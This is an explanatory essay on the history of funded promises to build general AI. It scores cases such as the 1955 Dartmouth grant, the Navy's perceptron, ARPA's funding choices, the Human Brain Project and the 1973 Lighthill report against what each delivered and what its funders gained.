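# The record of funded promises to build general AI

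## What counts as a funded promise of general AI

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of work on what they named "artificial intelligence", and the foundation gave them $7,500 (Rockefeller Archive Center). In April 2026 a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in its seed round, usually a start-up's first large sale of shares. Fortune (2026) called it Europe's largest seed investment ever. In December *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) announced $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, a company then about three months old.

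A named project makes a funded promise when it asks someone for money, claims that it will build general AI or complete a stated step towards it, and then receives money from them. A dated promise also gives a year or period for delivery. The funder can be a foundation, a government agency, a donor, a company or an investor.

A forecast made to no funder is one of several things that resemble funded promises but don't count as them, because its author owes no funder anything if it fails. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress by 1978. Nobody had paid for that forecast, and by 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives both dates.

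An aspiration is a stated aim to build general AI with no date and no test of success. One example is Ineffable's public mission to "make first contact with superintelligence", as reported in *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from the company's law firm, Cooley. An investor could not show on any particular day that the company had failed. Discovery Loop's announcement does not state even an aspiration of this kind, since Dean wrote of solving important problems in machine learning, science and engineering and did not mention general AI.

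A newspaper's paraphrase is also unreliable because the reporter may have heard something the funder never did. Promises of narrow AI, meaning a system for one kind of task, are counted separately. In the 1980s companies paid for expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in a single field. One of them, R1, configured computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the firm about $40 million a year. Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about products like R1, so the slump that followed is weak evidence about promises of general AI.

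Whether a project kept its promise can also depend on how "general AI" is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level in a wide range of fields. The paper also reports how much forecasts vary with the wording of the question. In a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines. If a project and its funder agreed on their own definition, the project should be judged by that one.

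### Three test cases

The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 counts because it named a project, a step towards general AI and a period, and a foundation paid for it. The history site Living Internet's *Dartmouth Artificial Intelligence (AI) Conference* reproduces the opening, in which McCarthy and his co-authors asked for two months and ten people to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. This was a fairly modest promise. They did not offer the foundation a thinking machine by the end of the summer, so the lack of one is not a reason to call the grant a failure.

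It is harder to decide whether a promise to simulate a brain counts. In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that it was not impossible to build a brain and that "we can do it within 10 years" (documentary transcript, Film Platform, 2024). If the work succeeded, he added, a hologram would come and address the conference. A simulated brain that could do that would presumably count as general AI, but Markram was speaking to a conference audience, not a funder. When he and his partners applied to the European Union in October 2010, they wrote in the Human Brain Project proposal that their main goal was to "pave the way" to simulating the complete human brain, and they set no date for finishing.

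Markram later disowned the larger ambition as well. *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (Yong, 2019) reports his explanation that he had wanted a test bed for neuroscientists' hypotheses and had never set out to make an artificial intelligence. But the 2010 proposal has passages about robots with "genuine intelligence" and about comparing them with human benchmarks. On balance, the project counts, though only barely, as an undated promise of a step toward general AI. A careful tally would give totals with and without it.

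Herbert Simon's predictions about AI do not count as a funded promise. Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made them on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, in an address later published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, and that in a "visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. This comes close to a promise of general AI, but no project undertook to deliver it, and Simon was not asking his audience for a grant. Such predictions may well have made funders more receptive, but nobody can trace a payment to them, so there is no sum to compare with the result.

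In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon described the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again. By then a computer had beaten the reigning chess champion in a match, but that happened in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. A funder holding a ten-year contract might not have considered that a success.

### Scoring the promise and the payoff

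Six facts describe a case: what the project promised, by when, to whom, for how much, what it delivered, and what the funder got. It helps to take the promise from documents written before the outcome, because people who work backward from the outcome tend to remember a promise that fits it.

The Human Brain Project's grant record on CORDIS, the EU's research database, describes a ten-year project. The first 36 months were for building early versions of six computing platforms, and the ultimate aim was to emulate the brain's computational capabilities. The EU paid €607 million. The project produced EBRAINS, a digital service with brain atlases, data and modelling tools, but no working simulation of a whole human brain. A panel of experts reviewed the decade for the European Commission. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's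 objective as research infrastructure and reports that it exceeded nine of its fifteen performance targets. That result is less impressive because the project set the targets itself. Still, the Commission's reviewers were pleased with the project, even though the promise made on the Oxford stage failed.

Whether a project kept its promise is a separate question from whether the funder did well by paying. A project can deliver or fail, and in either case the funder can gain or lose.

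A broken promise can also pay. Cooley gives Ineffable's value after the April round as $5.1 billion, so one per cent of the company cost about $51 million. If someone offers twice that price for the same shares next year, the first buyer can double the money and leave, whether or not the company ever makes contact with superintelligence. Foundations have their own version of this. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an American association of donors, credits the $7,500 Dartmouth grant with opening a "vast and valuable new area of knowledge", a return that does not depend on how much the group finished that summer. (The credit is generous. IBM, Bell Laboratories and RAND also supported the meeting by sending researchers, and the field might have formed without it.)

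In the remaining combination, a laboratory keeps its promise but its backers lose money. A rival may offer the same thing a month later for less. Or the laboratory may need so much new capital that it sells shares repeatedly, leaving its earliest backers with a very small stake.

### What different funders pay for

What a funder needs in order to be satisfied depends on the form of the money.

| Form | What the money buys | What satisfies the funder |
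|---|---|---|
| Grant | Work on a stated problem | Competent work, and knowledge or tools that others can use |
| Contract | A specified result or service | Delivery that meets the specification |
| Donation | Support for a cause | Signs that the group still serves the cause |
| Equity | Part-ownership of a company | A higher share price, or a share of profits |

Only a contract ties payment closely to the promised result. A grant-maker can refuse to renew a grant but rarely gets money back when an honest attempt fails, and a donor has even less leverage. A shareholder still owns part of the company if it quietly drops its original aim.

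Real funders mix these motives. The UK government-owned British Business Bank invested in Ineffable's round alongside venture capital firms. Its investment director, George Mills, told UKTN (2026) that superintelligence was a significant opportunity and that the bank wanted strategically important firms to grow and stay in Britain. Ineffable could grow and stay in Britain without building superintelligence. Discovery Loop's round drew more than 200 individual investors, many of them scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Some may care about the research as much as the return.

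### The two errors

A funder can pay for a claim that turns out false, or refuse one that turns out true. How to trade one error against the other depends on the stakes. Suppose that backing a project costs C, and that the funder gets back something worth V if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If p is the probability that the claim is true, paying is worthwhile on average when

p × V > C, or equivalently p > C / V.

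An investor who stands to get back fifty times the stake needs only a better than 2 per cent chance of success, while an agency that would receive work worth twice the contract price needs a better than 50 per cent chance. The investor can therefore sensibly fund many claims that turn out to be false, so a large investment is poor evidence that the investors believe the claim, let alone that it is true. The weakest part of the calculation is the payoff, V, because the person asking for the money usually supplies the figure, and a large enough V makes funding look worthwhile at almost any probability of success, p.

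A mistaken refusal can also be harder to detect than money spent on a false claim. The spending appears in the accounts, but a refused project may end for lack of money without anyone finding out that it would have worked. Funders sometimes deal with this by granting less than requested. McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 and two months. Robert Morison of the foundation gave him $7,500 and five weeks, and described the grant as "a modest gamble for exploring a new approach".

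### Base rates and calibration

Someone still has to estimate p. One place to start is the base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the promised result arrived. The cases chosen as comparable are the reference class. Suppose a foundation finds that, of 40 teams that each promised a household robot within five years, 4 delivered. The base rate is 10 per cent. If the foundation counts only the 8 teams that already had a prototype when they applied, and 3 of those delivered, the base rate is 37.5 per cent. Both figures are correct, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference class.

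Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a programme officer at the same foundation gives each of 20 new teams a 30 per cent chance of delivering, about 6 should deliver. If only 2 do, the officer was probably too hopeful, though nobody could have proved any single judgement wrong.

Base rates and calibration are both hard to apply to general AI. Until somebody builds it, every promise whose deadline has passed will have failed, so the base rate of success stays at zero until the day someone succeeds, when it is no longer a guide. A run of failures also doesn't prove that success was impossible. If 20 independent projects each had a 5 per cent chance of success, all 20 would fail about 36 per cent of the time. On calibration, Sarma and colleagues list a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main gaps. Promises of a step towards general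 AI are more informative, since a step can succeed or fail long before the whole effort does.

### Why the record is skewed

Any faults in a list of promises carry over to the base rate calculated from it, and most pitches are never listed. Dean's post and Cooley's notice give the sum, the lead investors and the mission, but anything the founders told investors about dates remains private. They may have promised investors a date for what they described publicly as an aspiration.

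The record also underrepresents failures, which makes the base rate of success look too high. Failed start-ups seldom publish an account of why they closed, while foundations have every reason to publicise a grant that helped to start a field. Collections of forecasts have a similar problem. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the forecasts in one set of 65 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom the transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most early papers in the field contain no forecast, and sceptics may have had less reason to write one down.

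Famous quotations, by contrast, become exaggerated in retelling, which adds broken promises that nobody made to the record. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and others at the laboratories accused the reporter of inventing quotations. The article also got Alan Turing's name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Minsky's denial is not conclusive, but the quotation is too doubtful to score.

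Simon did write in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be capable of any work a man can do, but this was also a forecast with no project or funder attached, so it is left out. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. That is a weaker reason to exclude it, since comparative advantage concerns what each party does relatively best, and people could keep one even if machines could do every job.

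Remembered amounts can also differ from archival records. McCarthy (1987) recalled asking the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000, but the archive shows a request for $13,500. The foundation paid $7,500 according to both sources, and McCarthy doubted that the group had spent all of it.

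## Grant proposals and funders' replies, 1955 to 1970

### The Dartmouth grant

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for rather little, though they started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They listed seven topics, including language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement and the role of randomness in creative thought. They admitted that little had been done on some of these. They wrote that the idea behind their approach to language had "never been very precisely formulated" and that nobody had worked out examples.

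Their individual statements to the foundation were even more cautious, and none gave a date for a thinking machine. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM wanted to make a machine show originality, either by copying the brain or by working up from real problems. He thought either approach would probably succeed eventually, but could not tell "how many years or generations it would take". Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the founder of information theory, warned that he might not be able to attend for the full two months. Minsky hoped that by the summer he would have a model of a learning machine nearly ready to program.

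Most of the $13,500 was for people: six salaries of $1,200, two of $700 for graduate students, and fares and rent. (The items in the budget add up to only $13,000.)

Warren Weaver, who directed the Rockefeller Foundation's work in the natural sciences, was well placed to judge the request because he was a mathematician and had written a book on information theory with Shannon. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American support for computing, describes both Weaver and his colleague Robert Morison as sceptical at first. Morison, a director of biological and medical research, pressed McCarthy and Shannon to widen the group, and they brought in Minsky and Rochester. Weaver then left the decision to Morison.

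Morison explained the "modest gamble" in a letter of 30 November 1955, now held by the Rockefeller Archive Center. He wrote that the field was challenging in the long run but "still difficult to grasp very clearly", and that his colleagues hesitated to risk a large sum on it so early. He cut the time and the money in almost the same proportion. The applicants had asked for about $1,550 a week, and he gave them $1,500 a week for five weeks.

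*In the beginning, Dartmouth created the AI and the hype*, an essay on an online forum, makes a case that he was too cautious, given what people knew in 1955. Its author expected to find the proposal absurd but was impressed, because the applicants were outstanding, they had picked sensible problems, and computers had just taken over calculations that had once needed skilled people. The essay concludes that a reasonable reader in 1955 would have thought AI was probably imminent. One commenter replied that it had always seemed obvious that everyday abilities, such as catching a ball, would be harder for machines than chess. Another asked how anyone could separate that feeling from hindsight.

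Morison could not judge the science himself, and the applicants had not named a result that would show him they had failed. A small grant let him see what they would do with five weeks without having to settle this argument. His weakness was probably his reliance on reputation. The National Research Council's historians think McCarthy would not have got the foundation's attention without Shannon, who had warned that he might not stay.

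The summer disappointed McCarthy. He had expected a lot of clever people to make substantial progress in a few months, and he told Nilsson (2007), in *Oral History of John McCarthy*, that this was "very much over optimistic". Participants came and went at different times. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose work was furthest ahead, stayed only a few days. McCarthy picked up the idea of list processing from them, a way to store data of varying size and structure, and in 1958 he built the programming language LISP around it. Minsky suggested that a program for proving theorems in geometry should try to prove only statements that were true in a diagram, and IBM hired a physicist who had such a program working by 1959.

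The foundation's money helped produce something valuable, mostly by allowing people to meet. The Air Force had paid for the work that Newell and Simon brought with them. McCarthy doubted that the group had spent even the $7,500 it received, so not getting the other $6,000 it had requested probably made little difference.

### The perceptron, 1958

The Rockefeller Foundation's support for computer science peaked with Dartmouth, and military money soon mattered far more. The US Navy's Office of Naval Research began supporting the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in July 1957, according to kube-dojo's *The Perceptron*, an unsigned online history that takes the date from Rosenblatt's own book. Rosenblatt worked at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo on the perceptron, a machine that learns from examples to sort patterns.

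In its simplest form a perceptron has a row of inputs, x₁ to xₙ, each of which is 1 if a light sensor is lit and 0 if it is dark. It multiplies each input by an adjustable weight and adds up the results:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The machine answers "square" if the total is above a threshold and "circle" otherwise. If it wrongly answers "circle", it raises the weights on the lit inputs, and if it wrongly answers "square", it lowers them. It leaves the weights unchanged after a right answer. In the Mark I, the version Rosenblatt's group built, small motors adjusted the weights by turning variable resistors.

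The Navy presented the idea of the perceptron to reporters in Washington on 7 July 1958. Rosenblatt simulated one on an IBM 704, a general-purpose computer, and after about fifty attempts it could tell whether the mark on a card was on the left or the right. The next day *The New York Times* printed a wire-service story on page 25. The story said the Navy expected the machine eventually to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. It also said the first perceptron able to read and write would be ready in about a year and cost about $100,000.

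The story attributes the list of abilities to the Navy. Rosenblatt's own claims were only somewhat more modest. He reportedly said that the perceptron would be the first device to think as the human brain does, and that it was possible in principle to build brains that could reproduce themselves on an assembly line and know that they existed. The story's opening sentence leaves out the words "in principle". The blame is hard to divide further because the story is a reporter's summary of a press conference.

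The finished machine had 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*. *The machine that learned too early* (2026), a blog post on the machine's history, reports that it told squares from circles with 99.8 per cent accuracy and, after 20 training examples, could tell an X from an E every time. The machine did learn, but it was still far from being able to read. It was probably late as well, since its operators' manual is dated 1960.

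The perceptron is an odd case of a funded promise because the funder helped to make the promise. The Navy had been paying Rosenblatt for a year when it called the reporters in, so it can hardly have paid because of what they printed. It is also hard to see the Navy as the victim of claims that its own officers made. The promise still counts as a dated promise of a step towards general AI because it had a date and a price, and as reported it failed.

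It is less clear whether the Navy benefited from its funding. In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not answer certain questions that look easy, such as whether a drawn figure is all in one piece. Funding for neural network research then shrank to almost nothing, according to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks with many layers of adjustable weights, where the perceptron had only one. The idea therefore brought large benefits, but decades later and mostly to others.

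### How ARPA chose whom to fund

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, was the largest early funder of AI and asked for few promises. It opened a computing office in 1962 under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. Until then AI projects had been small. At MIT, McCarthy and Minsky had started theirs after they met the head of a military-funded laboratory in a corridor and asked him for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a keypunch. He provided these and six graduate students.

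Licklider chose people before projects. "I think I was a good picker of people," he told Aspray and Norberg (1988), in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview*. In an earlier job he had given young psychologists a verbal analogies test and hired anyone who scored 85 or better. He could not very well test professors, so at ARPA he relied on his acquaintance with the field and on visits to laboratories. An assistant, Colonel Cleven, met the many strangers who came with something to sell, and found perhaps one in 30 or 40 worth pursuing. Licklider once thought a proposal on mathematical methods in engineering was good but refused it because he could not tell whether the idea was new.

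This way of funding risked favouring friends. Licklider avoided giving contracts to Bolt, Beranek and Newman, the consulting firm he had come from, but McCarthy and Minsky had both been consultants to him there. In *An Interview with John McCarthy* (Aspray, 1989), McCarthy recalled that when he moved to Stanford in 1962 and applied for money, Licklider balked at first because the two had been too close. McCarthy suggested sending the proposal out for review. Licklider didn't do that, but eventually gave him a small contract.

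The written proposals mattered less than for most grants. Licklider demanded a "statesmanly" document for Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT and his first big contract, because many people in the Pentagon would read it. For other projects, he sometimes more or less wrote the proposal himself when a good researcher could not see why it needed milestones. Some of the milestones in ARPA proposals may therefore be Licklider's, which makes the proposals a less reliable guide to what researchers believed.

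Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI "with few specific objectives", in the National Research Council's words. McCarthy had a similar experience at Stanford, where ARPA always gave him less than he asked for without telling him what to leave out. Officials occasionally asked for overdue reports, but McCarthy saw no sign that anyone read them. He preferred to stay away from Washington and "get the money by mail order".

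Licklider could be relaxed because his programme did not depend on general AI. His main aim was interactive computing, in which many people would share a machine and work with it directly. In a 1960 paper, which Muehlhauser quotes, he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily important thinking on their own before 1980. He expected people and computers to work as partners in the meantime, for a period that might last 10 years or 500. Given that range, a confident date for general AI would hardly have persuaded him to give a project more money. Time-sharing would be useful to the Defense Department however long general AI took, and AI researchers were among the people who most wanted it.

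The method depended heavily on who chose the recipients, and it kept most of the money within a small circle. MIT, Carnegie Tech and Stanford became the main centres, and ARPA helped to move people between projects. ARPA recruited Edward Feigenbaum in 1964 for a time-sharing system at Berkeley, and a year later he went to Stanford to do AI research on ARPA money, according to the abstract of Aspray's *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (1989). The University of Texas at Austin took up AI in the late 1960s and, as far as McCarthy knew, never got any ARPA money for it.

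### Stanford and the ten-year machine

In a 1988 book quoted by Muehlhauser, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy started the Stanford project in 1963 hoping to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years, an aim Moravec called "then-plausible". If true, this would be the clearest dated promise of general AI from this period. Moravec had been McCarthy's student, but he was describing events from years before he worked there.

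McCarthy remembered promising much less. He told Aspray that in his first proposal the group would be "assembling a Heathkit in a couple of years". A Heathkit was a box of electronic parts that hobbyists wired and soldered into a radio or similar device. McCarthy thought he could buy a suitable remote-controlled arm, of the kind used to handle radioactive material, and connect it to a computer that could see. "One only recognizes the difficulties that one can immediately see," he said, and he had not realised that the development of such arms had stopped after the war.

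That was a promise to take a step towards general AI by a set date, and the laboratory did not keep it. Earnest (1973), in *The First Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence Research at Stanford*, reported to ARPA on what the money had bought. Support began on 15 June 1963 with six people. Ten years and $9.2 million later, the laboratory had 128 members and a robot arm that could assemble a car's water pump. A camera located the pump's base, and the arm pushed the base against stops, slid pins into two of the holes to line up the gasket and cover, and drove in six screws. The tools stood in fixed places and a feeder supplied the screws. This was impressive for 1973, but the job needed no wiring or soldering, and the laboratory had taken about five times as long to get there as McCarthy had allowed for the Heathkit.

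Earnest's report also gives the laboratory's "ultimate goal", which was to understand thought and perception well enough to make a computer perceive, understand and act in ways that only humans then could. This counts here as an aspiration because it has no date. The ten-year report doesn't mention any promise by McCarthy to give ARPA a fully intelligent machine by 1973. It would have been the natural place to explain a failure to deliver one, but people seldom remind a sponsor of a missed deadline, so the omission is only weak evidence that he made no such promise.

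*Proposal for Continuation of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project* (McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues, 1969) asked ARPA for $1,975,859 to cover eighteen months. Its abstract names research areas such as speech recognition, controlling machines in the physical world and representing knowledge, but it does not promise a fully intelligent machine or give any ten-year date.

The 1963 and 1965 proposals matter more, because ARPA was then deciding whether to start the project and whether to enlarge it. In *NASA proposal for McCarthy and Lederberg*, written in June 1965, the Stanford administrator Langle (1965) reported word from ARPA that it would put $1.5 million into the request McCarthy had made that March. Feigenbaum's papers in the Stanford archives include a copy of that request, McCarthy's *Proposal for Expansion of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project* (1965). Unless the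 ten-year goal is found in that request or in the 1963 proposal, Moravec's sentence should count as a later recollection of McCarthy's hopes, not as a promise to a funder.

Moravec's own later account, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), casts a little doubt on the ten-year goal. It reports that McCarthy thought existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI, but that the field still needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that human-level AI would take five to 500 years. He may have been more hopeful in 1963, but these views don't fit a ten-year schedule.

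### MIT and the *Life* quotation

In November 1970, *Life* published the "three to eight years" remark, which Minsky denied making. The next month, he and Papert described their plans to ARPA, which was funding them, so readers can compare the disputed quotation with what they told their funder.

In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) set out three immediate goals: machines that could see and handle objects, programs that could understand ordinary language, and help with advanced applied mathematics. In the longer run, they hoped to make large AI programs easier to write and to give them more common sense. Their objectives include no date for general intelligence.

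They wrote that AI was already quite good by human standards at puzzles, games and other "toy" problems, but that on anything requiring an understanding of space, time, economics or what people want, "today's programs hardly approach the competence of a small child". They hoped to build a vision system that could make sense of a desk littered with books, pens and telephones. Existing systems worked only on simple, clean shapes with few shadows.

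Minsky and Papert were equally candid in the technical part. They wanted to use PLANNER, a new programming language in which a programmer could leave a standing instruction of the form "whenever X happens, do Y". They called such instructions demons. After giving several examples of what demons might do, they admitted that they had described them "wishfully", because the version of PLANNER then running supported only a restricted kind.

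The proposal gives some support to Minsky's denial. It described programs as worse than a small child. It is just possible to believe that and also expect programs to match an adult by 1978, but someone with that expectation would surely have mentioned it to the agency he was asking for money. The *Life* reporter's other mistakes give the denial more support. The article described the robot Shakey as able to explore the moon for months with no help from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

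Minsky was more optimistic in public, though. In a 1967 book he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved", which goes well beyond anything in the objectives he gave ARPA three years later. Nobody disputes that he wrote this, so it is a better example of the period's overconfidence than the quotation in *Life*.

### IBM, Simon and Dreyfus

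ARPA's officials had warnings about AI. IBM, which had helped to start the field, had already lost interest in it. According to the National Research Council, an internal IBM report argued strongly against broad support for AI around 1960, though some work on chess and checkers continued. McCarthy spoke of a "purge" in 1959 and blamed it partly on a philosopher who thought that AI could never work. He had also heard that IBM feared for its image, because it was trying to sell computers to businesses and did not want to frighten them with machines as clever as people. If concern for its image was the main reason, IBM's withdrawal is poor evidence of what its experts thought of the science.

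Herbert Simon's predictions were the most obvious target for a sceptic. In a 1957 talk he made his chess prediction and also predicted that within ten years a computer would write music that critics took seriously. He already had results by then. The Air Force had paid, through RAND, for the Logic Theorist, a program by Simon, Newell and the programmer J. C. Shaw that proved theorems from a famous textbook of logic. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, first ran that same year. The Air Force and the Navy were still paying for most of this work in 1960, when Simon made his forecast about machines doing any human job. They had begun funding it before his 1957 talk, and it had produced working programs.

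RAND also paid for the best-known attack on the field. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, then at MIT, spent part of 1964 as a consultant at RAND and wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND issued in December 1965. In game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, he found early success on simple tasks, then a slowdown when researchers tried harder ones. He argued that researchers had mistaken the early success for progress towards the final goal, which he compared to climbing a tree and reporting progress towards the moon.

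Dreyfus argued that a good chess player notices that one part of the board looks promising before working out any moves there. People also use their situation to interpret ambiguous sentences, and pick out what is essential in a problem without checking every detail. The programs of the day had to search through possibilities or follow explicit rules. Dreyfus thought this difference would stop them, and that faster computers would not help much.

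AI researchers reacted badly to Dreyfus's criticism. In 1968 Papert replied with an MIT memo, subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies", that accused him of misunderstanding the programs he had criticised. The more famous reply was a chess game in 1967. Dreyfus had mocked the weakness of chess programs and mentioned one that had lost to a ten-year-old. He then played Mac Hack, a program written at MIT, and lost, which delighted his critics. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of 1965 and had never said that a computer could not beat him.

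The game proved very little about Dreyfus's main argument. A program that can beat a philosopher at chess may still be unable to translate well, and within a year of his paper a government committee had reported that machine translation had stalled. Dreyfus was the better guide for a funder who wanted to know whether general AI would arrive in ten or twenty years, and an official with no training in philosophy could have checked the pattern he described. But he was too confident about the limits of computers. They now translate well and play better chess than anyone alive, so a funder who had given up on AI for good because of his paper would have made a serious mistake.

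Muehlhauser guesses that Dreyfus would have persuaded him at the time, but he can't be sure. ARPA kept funding AI research. In 1966 the Stanford Research Institute opened another AI centre, which built Shakey with ARPA's support. By December 1970 Minsky and Papert were telling ARPA that success on toy problems did not carry over to real ones, which had been a large part of Dreyfus's argument. McCarthy recalled that at about that time ARPA's officials began to ask what he would do for them in the next two years.

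## Government reviews of national AI programmes

### The Lighthill report

By the early 1970s, governments had been funding AI research for about ten years. Britain's Science Research Council had helped set up a department at the University of Edinburgh under Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker who wanted to build intelligent robots. The council wanted an outsider's opinion of AI research, so its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill to survey the field. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician who worked on fluid dynamics and had no background in AI.

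The council published Lighthill's survey with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), but people disagree about why it wanted the survey. Lighthill mentioned a growing number of grant applications. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, adds that officials thought British AI was not delivering what it had promised, and that Edinburgh and Sussex both wanted expensive American computers. Howe, who ran one of the research groups at Edinburgh, blames quarrels among the senior staff there in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), writes that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing its money from Michie's laboratory. All of these explanations could be true. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, drew on Lighthill's papers and found that the council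 had steered him before he began, so the review was less independent than it looked.

Lighthill also worked quickly, spending two months reading, writing letters and talking to researchers. He called the result a "highly personal view". A later expenses claim, which Agar cites, shows 39 days of work at £12.60 a day.

Lighthill sorted AI into three categories by purpose. Category A was advanced automation, which meant replacing people at particular tasks such as reading print or assembling products. Category C was the use of computers to test theories about the brain and nervous system. He called the work between them category B, for both "bridge" and "building robots". It covered machines that imitated human abilities, such as seeing, handling objects or playing chess, without doing a useful job. He thought this work worthwhile mainly for what it contributed to automation and brain research.

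In his 1973 review for Britain's Science Research Council, James Lighthill found respectable but disappointing progress in automation and brain research. He thought the robot-builders had failed by their own standards, and that a general-purpose problem-solving program seemed "as remote as ever". After 25 years of work, chess programs played at the level of a good county club player. Speech recognition worked only with very small vocabularies. Meanwhile, control engineers had built an automatic landing system for aircraft without using AI, and the regulator had certified it after demanding a failure rate below one in ten million.

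Lighthill attributed much of this to the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as its knowledge grows. Suppose a program stores n facts and solving a problem may require any combination of them. There are 2ⁿ combinations, which is about a million for 20 facts and a trillion for 40. Because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more facts. A program therefore needs some way to ignore most of the combinations.

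Lighthill argued that in the programs that worked, people had supplied the necessary knowledge of the subject. He praised DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, and Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which could discuss, in English, toy blocks on an imaginary table. Both contained a lot of detailed knowledge about a very small subject. Winograd's program needed a large computer to hold even a slow conversation about the blocks, and Lighthill expected the same methods to fail on a much wider subject because the number of possibilities to search would grow too quickly.

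Lighthill reported letters from "able and respected" researchers who told him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. These claims were close to dated promises, because the letters went to a reviewer whose report would affect grants. But Lighthill did not name the writers or connect their claims to any project, and the writers were careful to describe only what was possible. They were also more optimistic than most of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, cited by Muehlhauser, only 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years.

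### The replies

In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* (McCarthy, 1974), McCarthy rejected the three categories because they left out the field's main scientific work, the study of information and problem solving independently of any application and of how brains do it. He argued that a chess player has to look ahead whether it is made of neurons or transistors. He was also unimpressed by the landing system because it relied on radio signals and a clear, straight runway, and he argued that a machine would need AI to land on a dirt strip with cows and potholes.

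McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. They used "heuristic" for any device that reduced it, whereas Lighthill used the word to mean stored human experience. McCarthy was right about this history, but it doesn't answer Lighthill's point that nobody had a general way round the problem. McCarthy conceded that some researchers had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general methods for proving theorems.

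McCarthy admitted much more under the heading "Did We Deserve It?" He thought too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how. Every so often, he wrote, someone invented a general scheme for intelligent behaviour and published predictions of what computers would achieve by certain dates, and the schemes turned out to be wrong. He asked the inventors to be more guarded. He thought AI had been "only moderately successful", making faster progress than most social sciences and slower than many physical ones. His assessment was fairly close to Lighthill's, although he plainly thought the work should continue. He also mentioned that he would lose a £250 bet if chess programs were no better by 1978. He lost when his opponent in the bet, the chess master David Levy, won the deciding match that year.

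Michie objected mainly to Lighthill's methods. Lighthill had acknowledged McCarthy, Minsky and other leading Americans, but according to Michie he had only read their papers and never asked for their views. Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. He also asked why Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see the robot research. Howe writes that by 1973 Edinburgh's robot Freddy II could assemble objects from a heap of parts.

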